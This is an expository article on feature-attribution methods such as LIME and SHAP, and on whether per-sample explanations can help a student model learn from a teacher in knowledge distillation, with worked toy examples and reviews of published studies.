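# Why explanations of single predictions are hard to learn from: per-sample feature attributions and global knowledge

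## Feature attributions and how one model learns from another

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input feature of a machine-learning model, that shows how much each feature contributed to the model's output. For example, a bank's model might estimate the risk that an applicant will default on a loan from features such as age, income and the number of open accounts. The attribution for one applicant might be +0.3 for income and −0.1 for age. Researchers developed attribution methods because the models that predict best, large neural networks and big collections of decision trees, are too complicated for anyone to read directly. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) names LIME and SHAP as the two most popular methods that need no access to a model's inner workings. Both explain the model's output for one input, or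 sample, at a time.

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Usually the teacher is large and accurate, and the student is small enough to run with little compute. The student might learn more if it also had the teacher's explanations, and so might a person who wants to know how a model behaves. Some researchers argue that explanations of single predictions are too specific to their sample to learn from, but others have trained students on them and report gains.

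### Knowledge distillation

*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces distillation to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues fitted a small model to the predictions of a large ensemble, a group of models working together. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) named the technique and gave it its usual form.

A classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1. Hinton and colleagues put a temperature T into it:

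qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures flatten the result. For example, three classes with logits 5, 2 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006 at T = 1, and about 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16 at T = 4. The order is the same, but the two unlikely classes now have enough weight to affect training. This is useful because much of what the teacher has learned is in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers, which the true label doesn't include. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a classifier that is shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one.

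Training works by driving down a loss, a number that measures how badly the student is doing. The distillation loss has one part for the true labels and one for the teacher's softened probabilities. Chowdhury, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Knowledge Distillation with Teacher's Explanation*, write it in this form, averaged over the training samples:

loss = (1 − λ) · CE(y, g(x)) + λ · T² · KL(p ‖ q)

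Here x is the input, y its true label and g(x) the student's probabilities at temperature 1, while p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T. CE, the cross-entropy, is small when the student puts high probability on the true label. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and grows as they become more different. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts of the loss. The gradient of the second part, which determines how that part changes the student's parameters, shrinks roughly as 1/T². Without the factor T² to compensate, changing the temperature would also change the balance. At very high temperatures, minimizing the second part amounts to matching the teacher's logits.

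Hinton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained only on the true labels made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's outputs at temperature 20. They then removed every 3 from the data used for distillation. After they raised the one parameter that sets how readily the small network predicts "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. Output probabilities alone can therefore pass on a lot, and an explanation has to add something to that.

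Recent work still uses this recipe. *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs* (2026) uses the two-part loss as its baseline. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) applies the softened-output part of that loss to language models, averaging the divergence over the positions in a text.

An explanation term enters as one more part of the sum:

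loss = distillation loss + weight · (mismatch between the teacher's and the student's explanations)

Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, use heat maps of the image regions that counted towards a class as explanations. They measure the mismatch between the teacher's and student's heat maps as 1 minus their cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of the values and ignores their overall size. Both maps explain the class that the teacher predicts, even if the student predicts another. Chowdhury and colleagues split the input into groups of features, measure how much each group's contribution diverges between teacher and student, and average this divergence over the groups.

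One reason to add an explanation term is that a student can match the teacher's answers while relying on different features. Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, distilled a large image classifier into a smaller one under five settings of temperature and weight. In all five, the student's fine-grained attributions scored below those of the same small network trained without a teacher. They tested only one pair of architectures on one dataset and did not try an explanation term, so their result does not show whether one would close the gap.

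Researchers score a student by its accuracy on the true labels and by its simulation accuracy, which is how often it predicts the same output as the teacher on inputs new to the student. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call simulation accuracy "agreement". A student can do well on accuracy and less well on agreement, because two models with the same error rate may make different errors.

### LIME

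A teacher small enough to compute by hand makes it easier to see what the attribution methods do. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, use the function

f = x1 + 2·x2·x3

Suppose each of the three features is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The average output is then 0. Feature 1 affects the output on its own, while features 2 and 3 affect it only through their product. Their product is an interaction, a joint effect that no sum of separate effects can reproduce.

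LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it to explain any classifier by fitting a simple model around one prediction. It runs as follows:

1. Describe the sample in units that a person can follow, such as words that are present or absent in a text, or patches of an image that are intact or greyed out.
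2. Make many perturbed copies by switching off random subsets of those units, and run the model on each copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, usually limited to a small number of units.
5. Read the coefficients of the linear model as the attributions.

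Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The accuracy had not revealed this problem. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

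A simplified version of LIME can be worked out on paper for the toy teacher. It uses each of the eight possible inputs once and divides an input's weight by three for each feature that differs from the sample. For the sample (1, 1, 1), the best linear fit is −½ + x1 + x2 + x3. For (1, 1, −1), it is ½ + x1 − x2 + x3. Feature 2 is 1 in both samples, but its coefficient changes from +1 to −1.

The size of that coefficient depends on the closeness setting. Around (1, 1, 1), it approaches 2 if only the nearest inputs count and falls to 0 if all eight count equally. The fit also does not match the prediction it is meant to explain, giving 2.5 at (1, 1, 1), where the teacher outputs 3. Ribeiro and colleagues state that faithfulness near one sample does not imply faithfulness elsewhere.

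### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) removes some of that freedom. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapts a formula from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players who contributed to it. In SHAP, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff.

Write v(S) for the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known. With nothing known, v is the average prediction. With everything known, it is the prediction itself. For a model with d features, the attribution of feature i is

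φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in average output when feature i joins the features already known. The first bracket is a probability. Put the features in random order, and it is the chance that exactly the members of S come before i. A SHAP value is therefore the average change that a feature brings about when the features become known one after another in random order.

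Along any one order the changes lead from the average prediction to the actual one, so they add up to the difference between the two, and so do their averages:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − average prediction

For the toy teacher, v takes these values at the two samples:

| Features known | v at (1, 1, 1) | v at (1, 1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
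| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | −2 |
| all | 3 | −1 |

Knowing only feature 2 does not change the average, because feature 3 is as likely to be −1 as +1, so the product averages to 0.

Three features can be added in six orders. Feature 1 adds 1 in all of them, so φ₁ = 1 at both samples. Feature 2 adds nothing in the three orders where it comes before feature 3. At (1, 1, 1), it adds 2 in the other three, so its average is 1. Feature 3 gets 1 by the same reasoning. The SHAP values at (1, 1, 1) are therefore (1, 1, 1), and they sum to 3, the prediction minus the average prediction of 0.

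At (1, 1, −1), feature 2 adds −2 in the same three orders, so its average is −1. The SHAP values are (1, −1, −1), which again sum to the prediction, −1. As with LIME, feature 2 has the same value in both samples, but its attribution changes sign. For SHAP, the reason is that it divides the effect of the product equally between features 2 and 3, and the product changes sign with feature 3.

Sivill and Flach also object that the three attributions at (1, 1, 1) are equal even though changing feature 2 or feature 3 there moves the output twice as far as changing feature 1 does.

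Lundberg and Lee proved that, with v fixed, Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind that meet three requirements. The attributions must add up as above. An absent feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same, whichever other features are known, its attribution must not fall. LIME has the same additive form, but its weights are chosen by rules of thumb, so it can break the first requirement, as it did in the fit that gave 2.5 instead of 3. Lundberg and Lee also found the weights for which a LIME-style regression returns the Shapley values, and named this method Kernel SHAP. Such approximations are needed in practice because the exact formula requires v for every subset of features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the limit for exact computation at around 20 features in general,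 although a fast exact algorithm exists for models made of decision trees.

### What stands in for an absent feature

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills in missing inputs from background data. The choice of background changes the attributions even when the model and the sample stay the same. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f = x1·x2 at the point (1, 1). Each feature gets ½ when the background is (0, 0). When the background is (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the background.

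There are also two ways to draw the fillings for the unknown features. Interventional SHAP takes them from background cases chosen regardless of the known features. Observational SHAP takes them only from cases that match the sample on the known features, so if a person is known to be tall, their missing weight comes from another tall person. The two methods agree when the features are independent, as they are in the toy teacher.

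*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much interventional and observational SHAP values can differ. Suppose the model is f = x1, and the data contain a second feature that is an exact copy of the first, both being 0 or 1 with equal chance. At (1, 1) the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is ½. Interventional SHAP gives the whole difference of ½ to feature 1 and nothing to feature 2. Observational SHAP gives ¼ to each because knowing the copy is as good as knowing the original, so feature 2 gets credit although the model never uses it. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP in the observational way and treated the interventional calculation as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional calculation is the right definition.

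Others object that interventional SHAP runs the model on impossible cases, such as (1, 0) in the example with the copied feature, where its behaviour may not mean anything. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they support each method with an experiment. For a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. They also simulated a drug response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of those 40 because it spread credit over genes that vary together.

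In distillation, the student is supposed to learn the teacher, as in the loan example, so the interventional version seems the natural choice for an explanation term. With either version, teacher and student need the same background data, or their attributions will differ for reasons unrelated to what the student has learned.

### One prediction or a whole dataset

LIME and SHAP produce per-sample attributions, also called local explanations. A dataset-level attribution, or global explanation, describes what the features do across a whole dataset or input space. In *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021) distinguish between asking why one example led to its prediction and asking what kinds of knowledge a model contains and how they affect its predictions. The simplest dataset-level scores are averages of per-sample ones, such as a feature's mean absolute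 SHAP value.

A "local" explanation applies to a single sample, but it need not describe how the model behaves near that sample. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested a function that jumps when its first feature crosses zero. Although one would expect that feature to matter more near the jump, SHAP and tabular LIME gave it a constant attribution on each side, regardless of the sample's distance from the jump, because both methods compare the sample with the whole population. An attribution can therefore depend on data from the whole population and still apply to only one sample.

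### Two kinds of student

A whole-input student receives all the features at once, as an ordinary neural network does. A separate method produces its explanations, and the explanation term compares them with the teacher's. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues train students of this kind. With SHAP, the term can help only while the student copies the teacher imperfectly, for instance when there are few training samples. SHAP values depend only on a model's inputs and outputs and on the background data, so a student that matched the teacher on every input would already have the teacher's SHAP values.

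The alternative is a student built of parts that each take one feature or one group of features as input. Chowdhury and colleagues call such a group a superfeature. In their design, each part is a small network that outputs class probabilities from its own group alone. The model adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, corrects for how common each class is, and applies a softmax to get the prediction. The parts' outputs serve as the explanation, so no separate method is needed.

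Chowdhury and colleagues arrange these models by the number of parts. A model with a single part containing every feature is an ordinary black box, while a model with one part per feature is additive, meaning that it sums functions of one feature each. More parts make the model easier to read and, in their account, less accurate. The toy teacher illustrates one reason for the lower accuracy, since no sum of separate functions of x2 and x3 equals their product.

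The difference matters when SHAP values are used as training targets. In a student with one part per feature, the part for feature 2 receives the input 1 at both (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), so it must give the same output for both samples. But the teacher's SHAP values for feature 2 are +1 at the first and −1 at the second. A student that receives the whole input can use feature 3 to distinguish the samples. So can a part that receives features 2 and 3 together, whose joint contribution is 2 at the first sample and −2 at the second.

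## The case that explanations of single predictions cannot train a student

Chowdhury and colleagues use this conflict between +1 and −1 as targets for the same feature value to argue against post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP, which explain a model after training. The same problem occurs in ordinary language. A model that rates film reviews might count "not" as negative in "not good" and as positive in "not bad", so anyone trying to learn from such explanations what "not" contributes will find two answers.

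### The one-to-many argument

The argument has six steps:

1. To learn from explanations, a student has to estimate a function from features to the teacher's explanations.
2. A post hoc attribution method measures how much each feature contributed to the prediction for one sample.
3. The same feature value can therefore receive different explanations in different samples.
4. This makes the relation between features and explanations "one-to-many".
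5. A function has exactly one output for each input, so the target function is "simply undefined".
6. A student therefore cannot estimate it.

Chowdhury and colleagues do not state step 1, but their conclusion depends on it. It also depends on what "features" means in step 4. Step 4 follows from step 3 if the word means the value of one feature by itself, but not if it means all the features of a sample together, because the other features may account for the difference. Researchers who train on such explanations can reply that their students see the whole input.

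A student with one part per feature can still be trained on contradictory targets. With squared error as the loss, each part learns the average of its targets for each input value. For the toy teacher f = x1 + 2·x2·x3, the SHAP values at any input are x1, x2·x3 and x2·x3. The part for feature 1 learns x1. The parts for features 2 and 3 get the target +1 as often as −1, whatever their input, so they learn to output 0 and the student's output depends on neither feature.

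The SHAP values don't help the student, but its design also limits how closely it can match the teacher. It can only learn a sum of separate functions, and no such sum comes closer to this teacher than x1, so the same student would also learn x1 if it trained only on the teacher's predictions.

### Explaining groups of features instead

Chowdhury and colleagues say the argument also holds for post hoc methods that explain groups of features. They list three: a version of Shapley values for groups by Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas; a method that three of the team had published in 2019; and LIME.

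Grouping can fail for the toy teacher. Suppose features 1 and 2 form one group and feature 3 is by itself. At (1, 1, 1), the group adds 1 to the average output if it comes first and 3 if it comes after feature 3, so its SHAP value is 2. At (1, 1, −1), it adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes after feature 3, so its SHAP value is 0. The group's attribution changes even though both of its features equal 1 in both samples.

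The claim is too strong in general, because grouping features 2 and 3 instead solves the problem. Grouping fails when features in different groups interact, and a post hoc method cannot prevent that. For example, if someone divides an image into patches because patches are easy to look at, the teacher may still combine pixels from different patches.

Chowdhury and colleagues propose a teacher that adds up a separate contribution from each group of features, so the sum contains no interactions between groups. They prove that these contributions are themselves Shapley values. They therefore object to using Shapley's formula on a teacher that can combine any features, not to the formula itself.

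### Whether there is a function to learn

Chowdhury and colleagues state their conclusion in several ways. They call the target function undefined, and they also write that a sample-specific explanation "ultimately is not useful for training a student" and that such explanations are "not conducive to knowledge transfer". An explanation could fail to be useful for at least three reasons, and different evidence is relevant to each. There might be no function to learn (the logical reading), the function might vary too much to learn from a limited number of samples (the statistical reading), or the attributions might add nothing to the teacher's predictions (the informational reading).

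The logical reading can be supported without an experiment, but it requires two cases in which the student receives the same input and the teacher's explanation differs. The toy teacher provides such a pair for a student with one part per feature, but not for a student that receives the whole input.

For the argument to apply to a student that sees the whole input, one complete input would need to have two different explanations. LIME can produce this because it perturbs the sample at random, so two runs may give slightly different coefficients. SHAP can too, if the software estimates the values by random sampling or the background data changes between runs. These differences are noise around a definite value. Averaging over many runs removes the random part, and keeping the same background data removes the rest. Training can also tolerate some noise in its targets, as it does with mislabelled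 examples.

The logical reading is therefore right about students that handle each feature separately and wrong about students that take in the whole sample.

### Whether the function varies too much

Even when a function exists, it can be too irregular to learn from the available samples. An extreme case is a teacher that multiplies twenty independent features, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. SHAP divides the output equally, so every feature gets the same attribution, either +1/20 or −1/20, and flipping any one feature reverses the sign of all twenty. A student that sees attributions for a few thousand of the 1,048,576 possible inputs can infer almost nothing about the others unless it works out that the teacher multiplies.

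However, this teacher's predictions flip just as often as its attributions, so a student would find the teacher equally hard to learn without any explanations. The statistical reading counts against explanations in particular only if the attributions are harder to learn than the predictions.

LIME gives some support to this case. Its linear model is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the teacher that is only supposed to be accurate near one sample. For the toy teacher, the simplified fit around (1, 1, 1) was −½ + x1 + x2 + x3. At (1, −1, −1), this formula gives −1.5 while the teacher outputs 3, so a student that applied the surrogate there would get even the sign wrong.

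Collecting many surrogates does not help much when there are many features. Suppose a text has twenty words that can each be present or absent, and each surrogate is reliable only for its own sample and the twenty inputs that differ from it by one word. A thousand surrogates then cover at most 21,000 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, or about 2%. The explanations do not describe the teacher's behaviour on the other 98% or show how to get from one surrogate to the next.

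The same is true of ordinary distillation, though. A thousand predictions describe the teacher at only a thousand inputs, but students still learn from them by generalising. A surrogate also shows roughly how the output changes around the sample, which a prediction alone does not. The gaps between surrogates are therefore a reason to doubt that a student will generalise from surrogates, but not proof that it can't.

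Experiments can test the statistical reading by training students on increasing numbers of samples and comparing their explanations with the teacher's on new inputs. The reading gains support if the explanations match on the training samples but not on new ones, or if the explanation term helps only when data are plentiful. If the term helps most when data are scarce, that counts against the reading, because an irregular target should do the most harm there. This reading is the most serious of the three objections to training a whole-input student, since no definition can rule it out and the answer may differ from one teacher to another.

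### Whether attributions add anything to predictions

Explanations that are easy to learn could also be useless, if they only repeated information already in the teacher's predictions. For example, a student that already matched the teacher on every input would gain nothing from SHAP values.

Real students see the teacher's outputs for a limited set of samples, and then an attribution can contain something new. Take a teacher with two features, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1 and outputs 0 otherwise. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75, and the SHAP values are:

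| Input | Teacher's output | SHAP value of feature 1 | SHAP value of feature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −0.125 | 0.375 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 |

The first three inputs have the same output, but their attributions all differ. At (1, 0), the attributions show that the prediction depends on feature 1, which the output alone does not show.

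This extra information comes from running the teacher on other inputs, which SHAP creates by filling in features with background data. A fair test would therefore give a comparison student the teacher's predictions on those same inputs, without attributions. If it did as well as the student trained with attributions, the attributions would only be another way of presenting predictions, and the informational reading would be right in practice. The attributions would be contributing something more if the comparison student did worse. Beating a student that saw only the original samples is weaker evidence, because the gain might come from the additional runs of the teacher.

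Chowdhury and colleagues probably do not hold the informational reading. They want explanations because they think predictions transfer only a fraction of the teacher's knowledge.

### From the preprint to the journal version

The October 2023 preprint did not test the argument, because none of the students in its experiments trained on post hoc explanations. The experiments compare the authors' design with students that had no teacher, with ordinary distillation, and with methods that match the teacher's internal layers. Chowdhury and colleagues later presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on machine learning and compression.

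*Harnessing Teacher's Explanation for Improved Knowledge Distillation*, the later journal version by Chowdhury, Liang and colleagues, repeats the argument almost word for word. The authors' copy has no date, but it cites conference papers from 2024. The journal version probably appeared after October 2025, because dblp's bibliography page for *Ben Liang 0001* has entries up to that month and does not include it.

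The new version is more specific about which methods it criticizes. The heading above the argument used to refer to the limitation of "existing explanation methods", and it now refers to existing methods based on feature attribution. The new version also adds a discussion of methods that do train students on explanations of single predictions. These methods use heat maps from class activation mapping (CAM) or its successor Grad-CAM, both designed for convolutional networks, a common type of neural network for images.

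Chowdhury and colleagues make three objections to these methods. One of the schemes uses a separate model to produce the explanations, which they think makes the explanations less effective. CAM and Grad-CAM work only for images. Calculating explanations after the fact also adds considerable computation to distillation, although they give no training times to show how much.

None of these objections is that the target function does not exist. If a student could not learn from such explanations at all, the computation they require and their restriction to images would hardly matter. CAM and Grad-CAM are restricted to images, but explanations of single predictions in general are not. *Explanation Guided Knowledge Distillation* (2024) applied three explanation methods to language models and reported that the explanations improved students' performance on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding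 tests.

In the journal version, Chowdhury and colleagues also trained a baseline student on explanations of single predictions, using Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' method of matching heat maps. They tested it on three image datasets with eight teacher-student pairs each. The baseline was more accurate than ordinary distillation in 23 of the 24 cases, and its average gain over all 24 was about 0.4 percentage points. Chowdhury and colleagues' own design beat the baseline every time, with an average gain over ordinary distillation of about 1.6 points. They conclude that explanations from a teacher built to be interpretable help a student more than post hoc explanations do.

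That is a much weaker claim than the one they kept from the preprint. Heat maps are one-to-many, like SHAP values, since the same patch of pixels can count towards the class in one picture but not in another. If this made the explanations useless for every kind of student, the baseline should not have gained anything from them. The gains are small, and some may be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, one of the datasets, they ranged from 0.04 to 0.26 points, and the reported margins of error cover the choice of test images but not the differences between training runs. Grad-CAM also uses the teacher's internal layers, which LIME and SHAP do not, so a gain from its heat maps does not show that LIME or SHAP values would help too.

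## The case that explanations of single predictions can train a student

One can reply to Chowdhury and colleagues that a student given the whole input has a definite target. If the teacher, the background data and any random choices are fixed, each complete input x has exactly one list of attributions φ(x), so φ is an ordinary function with d inputs and d outputs. For the toy teacher f = x1 + 2·x2·x3, the conflicting targets of +1 and −1 for feature 2 belong to two different inputs.

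The case for training on attributions also requires that a network can learn φ from a realistic number of samples and that attributions contain information missing from the predictions on those samples.

### Networks that predict attributions

Evidence for the first claim comes from research on computing SHAP values faster rather than on distillation. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a network, the explainer, that takes a complete input and returns all its SHAP values in one pass.

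Calculating exact SHAP values for a whole training set would have cost too much, so they used another property of Shapley values. For one sample, Shapley values are the solution to a weighted regression. Among all lists of d numbers that add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, they are the list whose partial sums come closest to the teacher's average outputs when only some features are known. The explainer's loss is the error of this regression, averaged over samples x and subsets of features S:

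loss = average of [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φ̂ᵢ(x) ]²

Here v(S) is again the teacher's average output when only the features in S are known, v(∅) is the average prediction, and the sum runs over the explainer's outputs φ̂ᵢ(x) for the features in S. The probability of picking a subset S is proportional to (d − 1) / [n · |S| · (d − |S|)], where n is the number of subsets of size |S|. Sampling excludes the empty and full sets. With three features, the six remaining subsets are equally likely.

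Each training step picks a sample and a subset S of the features, runs the explainer, and shifts its d outputs by equal amounts so that they add up to the right total. It then compares the sum of the outputs for the features in S with v(S) and adjusts the explainer's parameters to reduce the squared error. Suppose the explainer outputs (1, 2, 0) for the toy teacher at (1, 1, 1), which gives feature 2 all the credit for the product. The total of 3 is right, but the squared errors over the six subsets add up to 8. They add up to 4 for the true SHAP values (1, 1, 1), so training moves the explainer towards the true values. The loss stays above zero even there, because features 2 and 3 interact.

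Jethani and colleagues proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the explainer with the lowest loss outputs the exact Shapley values. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) also gives an upper bound on an imperfect explainer's distance from the exact values, and this bound shrinks as the loss approaches its minimum.

The explainers were fairly accurate. Jethani and colleagues tested them on four tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features. On three of these, the original Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the model per sample to match the accuracy of one pass through the explainer. Explainers trained on only a quarter of Imagenette, a set of about 13,000 photographs, still outperformed most other explanation methods on two tests of whether the highlighted regions mattered to the classifier. They should have done badly if φ were too irregular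 to learn from limited data.

In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) showed that an explainer network can also learn from noisy estimates of the attributions, which take little compute. Suppose the estimates are unbiased, meaning that they average out to the true attributions over many runs. The expected squared error against the noisy targets then equals the squared error against the true ones plus a constant, the variance of the noise. The same explainer minimizes both errors, so noise slows training but, unlike bias, does not change what the network should learn. The method also works for LIME, whose bias shrinks as the number of perturbed copies grows.

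Results on other data are less favourable. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) compared explainers from repeated training runs by how similarly they ranked the features of a text. With the full training data, the rank correlation between runs was 0.77 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.76 on Yelp reviews. It fell to 0.45 and 0.40 with a tenth of the data. With so little data, the φ that a network learns depends heavily on the training run.

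Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, gave explainers far fewer SHAP examples, only two to ten per dataset, and the teacher's predictions. They write that two examples can be enough for high fidelity. But when the teacher was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, no explainer with two examples had a correlation above 0.42 with the true values on any of the 11 datasets. With ten examples, the correlation for one pretrained explainer ranged from 0.23 to 0.96 and was above 0.5 on six datasets. How easy φ is to learn depends on the teacher and the data.

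Current work still uses the FastSHAP objective. Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, apply it to models of physical processes such as the spread of heat, and their explainer works on grids of different sizes without retraining. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, put the explainer and the predictor in the same network. It predicts by adding contributions to a base value:

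f(x) = base + φ₁(x) + φ₂(x) + … + φ_d(x)

This resembles an additive model, except that each contribution depends on the complete input and can therefore reflect interactions. A loss like FastSHAP's pushes the contributions towards the network's own Shapley values. With this loss, the contributions accounted for 96% of the variation in Kernel SHAP values over 14 datasets, compared with 18% for the same network without it.

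The network's average score for telling classes apart was 0.848, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same architecture scored 0.837 without the Shapley loss, and a standard version without separate contributions scored 0.848. One network can therefore both predict and explain without losing accuracy. But the experiment had no separate teacher, so it does not show that a teacher's attributions would help.

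### What an attribution can add to a prediction

A linear teacher makes the second claim easy to check. Take

f(x) = 2·x1 − x2 + 0.5·x3

and suppose every feature has an average of 0. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, give the SHAP values of a linear model with independent features as

φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of feature i. At x = (1, 3, 2), the SHAP values are (2, −3, 1) and the prediction is 0. Infinitely many linear models output 0 at that point. But dividing each SHAP value by its feature value gives 2, −1 and 0.5, which are the teacher's weights. The SHAP values also add up to the prediction, so the average prediction is 0 and the teacher has no intercept.

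One sample with its attribution is enough to find all four numbers, the three weights and the intercept. A student that saw only the teacher's outputs would get one equation per sample, so it would need four samples. With 1,000 features, it would need 1,001 samples, while a student that also saw attributions would still need only one.

This works only if the student knows that the teacher is linear and knows the feature averages. The sample also must not contain a feature at its average, because that feature's SHAP value would be 0 whatever its weight.

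Attributions reduce the number of samples the student needs, not the number of times the teacher must be run. With three features, the exact SHAP formula uses v for all eight subsets, but four runs would be enough to find the weights of a linear teacher: one with every feature at its average, and one for each feature with only that feature changed. A student given those four outputs would learn as much as one given the attribution.

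The linear teacher also avoids the one-to-many problem, because a given feature value always gets the same SHAP value. Interactions make attributions harder to read. The toy teacher's SHAP values at (1, 1, 1) are (1, 1, 1), the same as for the linear model x1 + x2 + x3. A student that assumed a linear teacher would infer three weights of 1 and predict 1 at (1, 1, −1), where the toy teacher outputs −1. As Bordt and von Luxburg point out, individual Shapley values cannot show whether a model has separate effects or interactions. A student that knew the teacher had the form a·x1 + b·x2·x3 could still find a = 1 and b = 2 from the attributions at (1, 1, 1), so the usefulness of an attribution depends on what the student already assumes about the teacher.

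A student can sometimes learn something from an attribution that it could not learn from any number of predictions on the dataset. When the data contain two identical features, as in the example from Janzing and colleagues, the teachers f = x1 and f = x2 make the same prediction on every sample, but interventional SHAP credits only feature 1 for the first teacher and only feature 2 for the second. Fonseca and Stoyanovich point out more generally that models with the same predictions can have different Shapley values. The difference is useful if the student later sees inputs such as (1, 0), which are not in the data.

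### Learning from derivatives

The most exact results about learning from more than outputs concern the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each feature. A gradient is a per-sample attribution, and it is one-to-many in the same sense as SHAP. For the toy teacher, treated as a function of continuous inputs, the derivative with respect to feature 2 is 2·x3, which is +2 at (1, 1, 1) and −2 at (1, 1, −1). If students can learn from gradients, then an attribution can vary from sample to sample and still be useful.

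Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, trained students to match a teacher's derivatives as well as its outputs. The name comes from Sobolev spaces, in which the distance between two functions includes the difference between their derivatives. With first derivatives only and squared errors, the loss for a student m and a teacher f is

loss = average of [ (f(x) − m(x))² + ‖∇f(x) − ∇m(x)‖² ]

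where ∇ stands for the gradient. They proved that such a student exists if the teacher has continuous derivatives and the inputs lie in a bounded, closed region. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, can then match both the teacher's values and its derivatives as closely as one likes. The theorem puts no limit on the size of that network.

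Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that learning a function from its values and derivatives never takes more samples than learning it from values alone, and that for some families of functions it takes fewer. Here, "learning" means ruling out every other function in the family. A cubic polynomial has four coefficients, so a student needs its value at four points, or its value and slope at two. If a teacher consists of separate linear pieces in d dimensions, the student needs the values at d + 1 points on each piece, or the value and gradient at one. The pieces of a real ReLU network share parameters, so Czarnecki and colleagues offer this last case only as an intuition for why derivatives help deep networks.

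In their experiments on distilling game-playing networks into smaller ones, students that also matched derivatives came closer to the teacher, especially with little data. Matching derivatives also lowered errors on six of seven standard test functions. The exception was Ackley's function, which is covered in small, rapid bumps. Matching its derivatives hurt when there were few samples and helped once there were enough. Ackley's function is therefore a real example for the argument that an explanation may vary too much to learn, though it is unusually bumpy.

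Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, explain why gradients help. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs. Add small random noise ξ with variance σ² to each feature, and ask the student to match the teacher on the noisy input. For one output, the expected loss is approximately

average of (T(x + ξ) − S(x + ξ))² ≈ (T(x) − S(x))² + σ²·‖∇T(x) − ∇S(x)‖²

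where T is the teacher and S the student. The formula is exact where both networks are linear over the range of the noise. Where they curve, there is a further term of similar size unless the outputs already agree. Matching gradients is therefore much like matching predictions on countless inputs close to each sample, which a student trained only on the samples never sees.

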